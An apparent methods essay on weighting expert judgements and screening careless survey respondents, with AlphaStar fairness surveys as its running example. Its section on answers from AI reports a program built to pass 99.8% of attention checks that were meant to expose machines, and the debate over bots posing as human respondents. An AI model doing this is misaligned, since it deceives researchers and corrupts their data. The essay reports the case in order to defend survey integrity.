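The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the best-known method for earning weights through test questions. He calls it the classical model. Respondents give ranges instead of single numbers, and the investigator scores the ranges as follows:

1. The investigator writes test questions with numerical answers that respondents don't know.
2. For each question, the respondent gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the true answer is no higher. These values create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.
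3. The investigator counts the share of true answers in each bin, sₖ, and compares it with the expected share, pₖ, by calculating T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), where N is the number of questions. An empty bin adds nothing.
4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated respondent would get a T at least this large by chance. The investigator reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
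5. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the investigator takes the smallest interval that contains everybody's values and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of that interval, the score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over all questions.
6. The respondent's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The investigator chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the test questions.

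The investigator then uses these weights to average the respondents' probability distributions for the questions that have no known answer. Suitable test questions for the AlphaStar survey might be:

- This ladder replay has the players' names and ratings removed. What was the winner's rating?
- A player rated 5,900 played 40 games against opponents rated 6,100 to 6,200. How many did the player win?
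- We ran 100 games between these two amateur-built bots on this map. How many did the first bot win?

Respondents can't look up the answers if the investigator uses private replays and runs the bot games specially.

Suppose a respondent answers ten such questions. One true answer falls below their low value, four fall in each of the two middle bins, and one falls above their high value. T is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. If an overconfident respondent has three true answers below their low value, two in each middle bin and three above their high value, T is 15.0 and the score is 0.002.

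The overconfident respondent's ranges may also be narrower. On a rating question with an interval from 4,000 to 7,000, a range of 5,000 to 6,000 with a middle value of 5,500 has an information score of 0.70. A range half as wide with the same middle value scores 1.31. If these scores are typical of the two respondents, the one with wider ranges still gets about 250 times as much weight as the overconfident one.

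In real panels of five experts with ten test questions, calibration scores typically vary by a factor of 10,000, according to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. In 12 of the 33 professional studies they analysed, each with four to 21 experts, the most commonly used version of the weights gave the combined answers the same scores as the best single expert. This was apparently because that expert received all the weight, which would give the panel an effective sample size of one under Kish's formula.

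Weighting answers by expertise may be better than weighting everyone equally. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

### Does performance weighting work on new questions?

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored both on the same test questions that had set the weights. That test favors performance weights, so they also used cross-validation. For each study, they calculated weights from 80% of the test questions, scored the combined answers on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least 26 studies only about 0.1% of the time.

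Performance weights had a much smaller advantage over equal weights on questions that were not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke multiply calibration by information to get a combined score. Performance weights had a combined score about 3.4 times that of equal weights on the original questions, but only 1.4 times on the held-out questions. The remaining gain came from information, since performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative but had an average calibration score only 75% of the equal-weight score. An investigator who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should might therefore prefer equal weights.

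The results for single best estimates are more encouraging. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and others, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predictions come from overlapping splits of only 62 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, also found that performance-weighted medians did better, using data from 530 experts and 580 test questions.

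Critics have found smaller gains from performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win at least nine about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant difference when they extended it to 40 studies.

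Cooke objects that removing one question biases Clemen's test against performance weights, because it favours whoever answered that question badly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. Weights proportional to how well each expert predicted the tosses would be equal. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. This is a good explanation of why the test might miss a real advantage, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is. Cooke also designed the model he is defending, so agreement from independent researchers would be stronger evidence.

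*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures of statistical accuracy to 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies and found that the measures behaved differently, so an expert's weight may depend on which measure the investigator picks.

Cooke's calibration score also assumes that the test questions are independent. If every bot in an AlphaStar test were stronger than anyone could reasonably expect, even well-calibrated respondents would miss most of the answers in the same direction, and this single surprise would make them look incompetent. Calleo (2026) simulated dependent questions in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, and the score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also estimates that in three social-science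 studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An investigator could reduce the problem by mixing questions about bots with questions about human players and different kinds of games.

### Weights for improving on the crowd

Another method rewards people for knowing something that the rest of the group doesn't. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, calculate how much each forecaster has improved the group's average in the past. For an event with two possible outcomes, their formula gives the group a score of

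100 − 100 × (o − m)²

where m is the group's average probability and (o − m)² is its Brier score, so higher is better here. They then remove one person, recalculate the score and take the difference. A person's contribution is the average of these differences over all the events they forecast. People with a positive contribution get weights proportional to it, and everyone else gets zero.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat give an event probabilities of 90%, 50% and 40%, and it happens. Their average is 60%, which scores 84. Without Ann, the average would be 45% and the score about 70, so she contributed 14 points. Without Ben the score would be about 88, and without Cat 91, so their contributions are −4 and −7. If all three had said 90%, removing any one of them would not have changed the score, so an easy question has no effect on the weights, even though all three would score very well on it.

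Budescu and Chen tested the method on a website where volunteers forecast current events. They included the 420 people who had forecast at least ten of 104 events, and predicted each event using weights calculated from the other events. A forecaster who says 50% every time would score 75.

| How the forecasts were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 86.5 |
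| Equal weights, all 420 people | 83.7 |
| Weights from each person's own past scores, best 220 people | 80.1 |
| Weights from each person's own past scores, all 420 people | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the equal-weight score and a perfect 100, and just over half of that gain came from choosing the right people. Weighting by past accuracy did worse than equal weighting. Contribution correlated only weakly with how much people said they knew, which is another reason not to rely on self-ratings such as Korzekwa's.

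Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later events, but they did worse on economic events, and the gain was smaller among professional forecasters. For inflation in Europe, contribution weights scored 61.0 and equal weights 57.9. For economic growth, both scored below 57.2, the score for spreading probability evenly over all seven possible ranges, so the forecasters had little knowledge to extract. An equal average of the six best contributors did best on inflation, with 62.6, but Budescu and Chen chose six by trying every group size on the same data.

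A one-off survey can't use contribution weights because it has no earlier forecasts to score. They would suit a standing panel whose members repeatedly forecast matches and benchmark results and could build up a record over a year or two.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to choose an answer without a record of respondents' past accuracy. Each person gives their own answer and predicts the percentage of others who will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

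Suppose a survey asks whether the December 2018 version of AlphaStar would have won most games in a long series against the champion. Sixty per cent of respondents say yes, but on average they expect 75% to say yes. "No" gets 40% when respondents expect 25%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and the method picks it even though most respondents say yes.

Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. Most people say yes in both cases, perhaps because everyone has heard about the ten wins and only a few know of a serious weakness. People know these percentages but not the true answer. They start by giving "yes" a 57% chance of being true, then treat their own view as evidence. Those who say yes will predict that about 80% of people say yes, and those who say no will predict about 67%. If the true answer is no, 60% say yes, and the average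 prediction is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67%, or about 75%. The average prediction always lies between 60% and 90%, so the true answer is more common than people predict.

In Prelec and colleagues' main example, most people wrongly said Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew it is Harrisburg expected to be in the minority. Weighting votes by confidence did not help, since both groups were about equally sure.

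Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The method needs a minority who know something and also know that most people don't, so it doesn't help when everybody has the same gap in their knowledge. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a setting in which the method was less accurate than a majority vote on answers from language models, which may not predict one another's answers as people do.

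Small samples are another problem. If 75% of a large population would say yes, a random sample of 20 has about a 10% chance of containing 12 or fewer yes answers. The 60% in the example could therefore be due to chance, in which case the method would reverse a correct majority.

### When there is no correct answer

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes combining judgements as a way to "track the truth". All the methods above assume there is a truth to track. This is reasonable for the number of games AlphaStar would win out of 100, even if nobody ever plays them, but it is much less clear for how fair the matches were.

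Suppose 12 of 20 respondents take "fair" to mean that both sides played under equal conditions, and rate the December matches 2 out of 10. The other eight take it to mean that nobody broke the rules of the game, and rate them 8. The plain mean is 4.4. If the second group knows StarCraft better and each of its members counts double, the weighted mean is 5.4. The weighting moves the result from the unfair half of the scale to the fair half by giving one definition more influence, without correcting any mistake. Other weights could produce any mean between 2 and 8.

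Test questions don't solve this. Someone who accurately estimates a bot's rating has shown that they understand the game, but not that a fair match should allow superhuman speed. Experts may have better concepts than outsiders, since professional players may know which advantages spoil a contest, and this may be a good reason to adopt their definition. An investigator who does so should argue for the definition openly and put it in the question, instead of settling the matter through the weights.

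Prelec and colleagues say their method can be used for questions nobody can verify, including legal and historical disputes. This is plausible where the evidence favours one answer and some people know more of it than others. But suppose 60% of respondents call the matches unfair, and respondents had expected 75% to do so, perhaps because the critics were so loud online. The method would then select "fair" as the answer. If the two groups mean different things by "fair", the gap shows only that respondents overestimated how many others shared the critics' view.

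Disagreement about fairness can come partly from factual errors. For example, some respondents may not know that AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map at once. The investigator can first ask respondents which definition of fairness they have in mind, then tell them the facts or weight answers by expertise among those who share a definition. If the groups still disagree, they probably disagree about what the match should have tested.

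### What to report

In a survey like Korzekwa's, the unweighted result should be the main one, because 20 self-ratings are weak grounds for giving anyone extra influence. The investigator can report the weighted result beside it, with the formula for the weights and the effective sample size. Both results should use the same kind of average. Comparing the unweighted median with the weighted median, and the unweighted mean with the weighted mean, would have avoided the confusion over the two-year forecast.

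It is best to choose the weighting formula before looking at the answers. An investigator who tries adding the self-ratings, multiplying them and applying several cut-offs will get a range of results, and may in good faith come to prefer the formula that gives the most interesting one.

A survey should also report results for players and AI specialists separately. If players give an average rating of 3 and AI specialists 6, a single weighted mean of 4.5 would hide the disagreement. Separate results let readers see it and decide how much each group should count. With ten people in each group, though, the survey can detect only large differences.

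If the groups agree, it hardly matters which one counts for more. But their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found in data from real expert panels that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

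## Finding and removing inattentive respondents

Removing a respondent is the most extreme form of weighting, because it gives all their answers a weight of zero. Investigators often do this based on a single question, as Korzekwa did with two of his 22 respondents. But a question that catches inattentive people can easily miss jokers, who may have read every word.

### Five different problems

Investigators can get unusable or misleading answers for at least five reasons:

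- **Not reading.** The respondent clicks at random, or straight down one column, to finish quickly.
- **Joking.** The respondent reads the questions and gives silly answers on purpose.
- **Not knowing.** The respondent reads carefully and answers honestly, but knows too little about the subject.
- **False eligibility.** The respondent claims to be, say, a Grandmaster in order to take part or get paid.
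- **Automated answers.** A program fills in some or all of the form.

These problems need different treatment. Novices belong in the survey if the investigator wants novices' views, but impostors don't, even if they answer carefully. Psychologists call the first problem careless or insufficient-effort responding. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from a society of organisational psychologists, describes it as well studied. Most attention checks target this problem.

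### What each tool catches

| Tool | Example in an AlphaStar survey | Mainly catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item | "Choose 4 on this line", in a list of ratings | People not reading | Jokers can pass it |
| Instructional manipulation check | A paragraph tells people to ignore the question below it and click the heading | People who skip instructions | Fails people who skim one long paragraph but read the rest |
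| Bogus item | "I have played StarCraft on the Moon" | People not reading, and some jokers | Some people have a reason for the "wrong" answer |
| Response time | Someone answers a 70-word question in three seconds | People who can't have read the question | Misses careless people who take their time |
| Run of identical answers | All 12 considerations get a 3 | People clicking down one column | Misses people clicking at random |
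| Inconsistent pair | Someone agrees that AlphaStar won only through speed and that it would have won at human speed | Both kinds of careless clicking | Careful people sometimes contradict themselves |

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced the instructional manipulation check in *Instructional manipulation checks* (2009). In their version, participants saw a list of sports below a block of text with instructions to ignore the sports and click on the title. Anyone who chose a sport or pressed "continue" failed the check.

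Curran and Hauser (2019) had people think aloud while answering bogus items and found that they sometimes had valid reasons for answers that counted as wrong. For example, someone who is paid every two weeks might agree with the well-known item "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" because half of it is true. Instructed-response items leave less room for interpretation. Kung et al. (2018) describe them as very successful at screening out careless people, but acknowledge that a wrong answer can have other explanations.

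Response times are useful only at the extremes. Most people need about 15 seconds to read 70 words, so an answer after three seconds is suspicious. But in one of Oppenheimer and colleagues' experiments, people who failed the attention check took 153 seconds on average and people who passed took 191, a difference too small to show which individuals were inattentive.

An investigator also needs more than one method because respondents are careless in different ways. In *Identifying careless responses in survey data* (2012), Meade and Craig found two distinct patterns, random and nonrandom, and different indicators detect each. Someone who picks ratings from 1 to 5 at random has about a one in 49 million chance of giving all 12 considerations the same rating, so a search for identical answers will almost never find them.

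### Checks that need game knowledge

Suppose the attention check is "Which race did AlphaStar play?", with Terran, Zerg and Protoss as the options. An attentive novice who has to guess will fail two times out of three, and so will someone clicking at random, whether or not they know the game.

If a sample of 20 has ten attentive people who know the answer, eight attentive novices who don't, and two careless people, the question will remove between five and six of the novices and one or two of the careless people, on average. About 80% of those removed will have read the question properly. If the novices thought the matches were fairer than the experts did, removing them will lower the average fairness rating, and the investigator may attribute the change to better data.

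An attention check should test only whether respondents read the question, for example "Choose Zerg here, whatever race AlphaStar played." An investigator who wants only respondents who know the game can add a knowledge test, but should call it that and report how many people failed.

### How common careless answers are

Meade and Craig studied undergraduates who filled in a long online survey for course credit. To detect careless answering, they used items designed for that purpose, response times, the consistency of answers, unusual combinations of answers and what the students said about their own effort. By these measures, about 10% to 12% of the students were careless.

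Failure rates on single checks vary much more widely. Oppenheimer and colleagues first tested their check on paper with three groups of students. Of 336 students who were considering a psychology degree and were presumably motivated, 17.5% failed, compared with 28.7% of 87 unmotivated students and 14.0% of another 57 unmotivated students who had a supervisor in the room. In a later experiment, 46% of participants failed an on-screen version. Only about 7% of more than 1,000 undergraduates failed a much shorter check, which asked them to click a small blue circle instead of a point on a scale.

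In *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015) summarise their research on attention checks in online political surveys. One check was a paragraph about decision making with an instruction to select both red and green, followed by the question "What is your favorite color?" Only about 60% to 70% of respondents passed, depending on the check.

The rates differ partly because some checks are easier to fail. Most people can name their favourite colour without instructions, so someone may skip a paragraph of them and still read the survey's other questions. A 40% failure rate is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of careless respondents. Among people who chose to answer a survey about a game they had followed, that share may be well below Meade and Craig's 10%.

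### What one check can achieve

Suppose 10% of respondents are careless, and an attention check catches 60% of them but also wrongly fails 3% of attentive respondents. Removing everyone who fails would correctly exclude 6% of the sample and mistakenly exclude another 2.7% (3% of 90%), or about 9% in total. About 31% of the people removed would be attentive.

The check also misses four in ten careless people, and the missed ones make up 4.4% of those who remain. Among 20 people kept, the chance that at least one is careless is about 59%.

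When fewer respondents are careless, a larger share of the people the same check removes are attentive. If only 2% of respondents are careless, 71% of those removed are attentive. If 30% are careless, that share falls to 10%, but 15% of those who pass are careless.

Using three checks helps, but it matters how the investigator combines them. These figures again assume that 10% of respondents are careless, and that passing or failing one check doesn't affect a person's chances on the next:

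| Remove anyone who fails | Careless people caught | Attentive people removed | Attentive share of those removed | Careless share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only check | 60% | 3% | 31% | 4.4% |
| Any of three checks | 94% | 8.7% | 46% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.8% |

Removing everyone who fails any check leaves the fewest careless people in the sample, but nearly half of those removed were paying attention. Removing people only if they fail two checks catches slightly more careless people than a single check does, and removes hardly any attentive ones. The gain will be smaller in practice because someone who misunderstands one trick question is more likely to misunderstand the next, though using different kinds of checks reduces this problem.

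### How far two exclusions can move a result

When an investigator removes two of 22 people, the plain mean changes by

mean of those kept − mean of all = (2/22) × (mean of those kept − mean of those removed)

On a scale from 0 to 10, the two means can differ by at most 10 points, so the result can move by at most 0.91 points. If they differ by three points, the result moves by 0.27. On Korzekwa's importance scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the limit is 0.36. A percentage, such as the share of people who call the matches unfair, can change by at most 9.1 percentage points.

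Forecasts in years have no such limit. If 20 people give an average of 4 years and two others write 100 as a joke, removing those two lowers the mean from 12.7 years to 4. Removing them would hardly change the median if most people had given similar answers.

When responses are weighted by expertise, the fraction in the formula is the removed people's share of the total weight. Jokers may well rate their own expertise 10 out of 10. If two jokers do this and the other 20 people have an average weight of 4.75, the jokers hold 17% of the weight, and removing them can move the average rating on a 0 to 10 scale by up to 1.7 points. An investigator can calculate these limits without knowing why anyone failed the check.

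### What careless answers do to the results

Careless answers usually make real differences harder to see. Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 213 people how much they would pay for a can of soda that a friend was fetching from either a run-down grocery store or a fancy resort. Earlier research had found that people pay more at the resort, but the full sample showed no such effect. People who passed the attention check offered $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. Those who failed offered $2.43 at the resort and $3.05 at the store, but their answers varied so much that the difference meant little.

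The effect in those who passed was not reliably larger than in those who failed, so this experiment alone is weak evidence for removing people. A second experiment, which put the check first and made anyone who failed try again until they passed, is better evidence. Fifty of 144 people failed the first time, and 35 of those passed on the second attempt. They then answered much like everyone else, offering $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store. Most of them apparently had ordinary opinions and just needed to read the question.

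Careless answers can also make unrelated variables look correlated, according to *Careless Responding*. Suppose that, in a larger version of Korzekwa's survey, 60% of attentive people rate the importance of the map as 1, 30% as 2 and 10% as 3. They rate the choice of professional player in the same proportions, and the two ratings are unrelated. If 10% of the sample is careless and picks numbers from 1 to 5 at random, the careless respondents average 3 on both questions, while everyone else averages 1.5. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two ratings is then about 0.25. With 200 respondents, the investigator would probably conclude that people who blame the map also tend to blame the choice of player.

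Removing inattentive respondents changes the makeup of the sample if some groups fail attention checks more often. In Berinsky and colleagues' surveys, women and older people were more likely to pay attention, and black respondents were less likely. StarCraft players are probably younger than the general public and more often men, so a check with a similar pattern of failures could remove people who know the game more often than people who don't. Berinsky and colleagues recommend reporting results for both attentive and inattentive respondents so that readers can see how they differ.

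### Checks that change later answers

An attention check can also affect later answers, because people who see one trick question may suspect that the survey contains more. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It’s a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on “Tricky” Tasks*, tested this in two online studies. Participants had an instructional manipulation check either before or after a set of reasoning problems. Those who had the check first solved more problems.

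This may not be an improvement, because an investigator may want to know what people think when they answer as they normally would. Hauser makes this point in *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions* (2015), a University of Michigan press release. In an AlphaStar survey, people who had just answered a trick question might look for a trap in "How fair were the matches?" when there is none.

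However, *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) found that answering an attention check first did not weaken several known effects of a question's context. So if a question about fairness lowers the ratings of strength that follow it, an attention check probably won't prevent this.

### Removing people after an experiment has begun

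Putting the check at the end avoids this influence but creates a worse problem if the survey contains an experiment. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) covers studies that show people different texts, test whether they understood the text, and drop those who didn't. Aronow and his colleagues found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped people because of a check given after the experimental text.

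They repeated one such study with 2,733 people. Participants read about a possible strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. Nuclear weapons were 90% effective in every version, while conventional weapons were 90%, 70% or 45% effective. Participants then answered a check question on whether nuclear weapons were equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. The original study had excluded everyone who answered incorrectly, and found that support for a nuclear strike rose each time the effectiveness of conventional weapons fell.

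When Aronow and colleagues kept all respondents, support for a nuclear strike was nearly the same in the 70% and 45% versions. Some people who had read the 70% version failed the attention check because they described the gap between 90% and 70% as large, while the investigators had chosen a different adjective. Dropping them removed people who were particularly likely to support a strike.

Dropping people who fail an attention check can bias the results even when failure rates are similar across versions. Of those who read the 90% version, 6.4% failed the check, compared with 7.5% of those who read the 45% version. But women made up 24.9% of those who failed with the 90% version and 63.7% of those who failed with the 45% version.

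Removing people who fail a check placed after a text can create a false difference between groups. Suppose an investigator gives half the sample a text about AlphaStar's camera and the other half a text about its speed, and neither text changes anyone's opinion. In both halves, a third of people think the matches were unfair. In the camera group, exactly that third fail the check. In the speed group, a third also fail, but all of them think the matches were fair. Among those who remain, nobody in the camera group and 50% of the speed group call the matches unfair, although the two groups had the same split of opinion before anyone was removed.

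Aronow and colleagues show that a check before the experimental text doesn't cause this bias, because the text can't affect who passes. The results then describe only people who pay attention, but the two halves are still comparable. An early check may make people think harder, but it affects both halves in the same way, so it is better for an experiment on question wording. If everybody gets the same questions, the investigator can put the check after the most important ones.

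### Impostors

None of the checks in the table tests whether people are who they claim to be. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a global industry of people who make money by filling in surveys. They share advice on getting into surveys, and some buy and sell worker accounts on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. He found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little or no English. An attention check might catch them, but it would miss an impostor who reads English well.

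Wessling, Huber and Netzer, in *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, suggest running two surveys. The first asks about people's characteristics before they have any reason to lie, and the second is open only to those who qualify. For example, an investigator could ask 1,000 people which of 20 games they play, and later invite those who named StarCraft. If the first question were "Are you a StarCraft player? We pay $20 to players", many more people would probably say yes.

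### Answers from AI

Attention checks also rely on programs being unable to answer sensibly. Westwood (2025) reports in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that an AI respondent he built passed 99.8% of standard checks. These included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions meant to expose a machine by asking for something few humans could do.

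If 99.8% is typical, passing a check no longer helps to show that a respondent is human. Suppose 5% of a survey's responses come from such a program and the rest from people who fail the earlier example's check about 9% of the time. After the investigator removes everyone who failed, the remaining answers look more careful, but the program's share has risen slightly, to 5.4%.

Westwood showed that a program can pass, which is different from showing that many programs already take surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three cases that they think he runs together:

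- A person gets help from a chatbot, usually with written answers.
- A program fills in a survey after a person gives it the link.
- A program lives in a survey company's panel, with its own account and history, and takes surveys without human involvement.

They argue that Westwood tested only the second case, while the third is much harder. Large panels keep a lasting identity for each respondent, compare their behaviour over time, check their devices and look for unusual patterns across accounts. A program would have to get past all of this as well as the attention checks. They also object that Westwood did not publish his code, so others can't verify the result. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

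Their distinction is useful, but it is not very reassuring for someone running a one-off survey. A form shared through an open link in a Facebook group has no accounts or histories to check, so the second case is enough to compromise it.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint, funded by Prolific, in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged responses were poor, while the AI chatbots the researchers tested outperformed humans on nearly all measures. The researchers therefore think most of the flagged responses came from older, simpler bots.

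Westwood, who had declined an invitation to work on the study, pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that nobody outside the company can test its tool. In the company's own fairly small test, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Even with no errors on the 124 human surveys, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, so every response it flagged from the 12 companies could have come from a person. The tool may also miss programs unlike the five in the test. The study is reasonable evidence that AI answers were still rare among participants with good records on those platforms, but Prolific's lead researcher says he would not confidently predict even the next couple of months.

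Verified invitations, such as single-use codes sent to Grandmasters' accounts, are a better defence for a survey of experts. They keep out bots run by strangers and most human impostors. They don't stop a real Grandmaster from giving the questions to a chatbot, so the form should ask respondents not to do this, and ask at the end whether they did. The investigator could also invite a few respondents to talk through their answers, which would be harder to fake and might reveal misunderstandings.

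### Rules for a small expert survey

It is better to prevent careless answers than to remove them, because a sample of 20 is too small to lose anyone. The Association for Psychological Science reports that some forms of carelessness can be reduced by warning people about the consequences, asking for their names on each page, or promising feedback on the quality of their answers. Asking for names would undo the anonymity of the codes, but an investigator could still use a warning. Ward and Meade's (2023) review, *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, also covers prevention, along with different levels of screening.

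An investigator could write down rules like these before inviting anyone:

1. Accept only responses with a valid code, and only one response per code.
2. Put two instructed-response items in the lists of ratings. If someone fails one, show the page again and let them correct it, but record the failure.
3. Also record whether anyone answers a page faster than a person could read it, or gives the same rating to all 12 considerations.
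4. Leave a respondent out of the main results only if at least two of these four signals are present.
5. Never remove anyone because they know little about the game, have an unusual opinion or make an extreme forecast.

The last rule will leave some joke answers in the data. But if investigators may remove a forecast because it looks silly, they can also remove one because it is inconvenient. The two longest forecasts in Korzekwa's survey might have looked like jokes in 2019, but they now look more sensible than the majority's.

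Fixing the exclusion rules in advance matters more in a small survey, because each person has a larger effect on the result. The investigator should report how many people each rule removed and give every main result with and without those people. If the average fairness rating is 3.1 with all 22 people and 2.9 without the two who failed the attention checks, readers can see that excluding those two makes little difference. If excluding them changes the answer to the survey's main question, the sample was too small to answer it.
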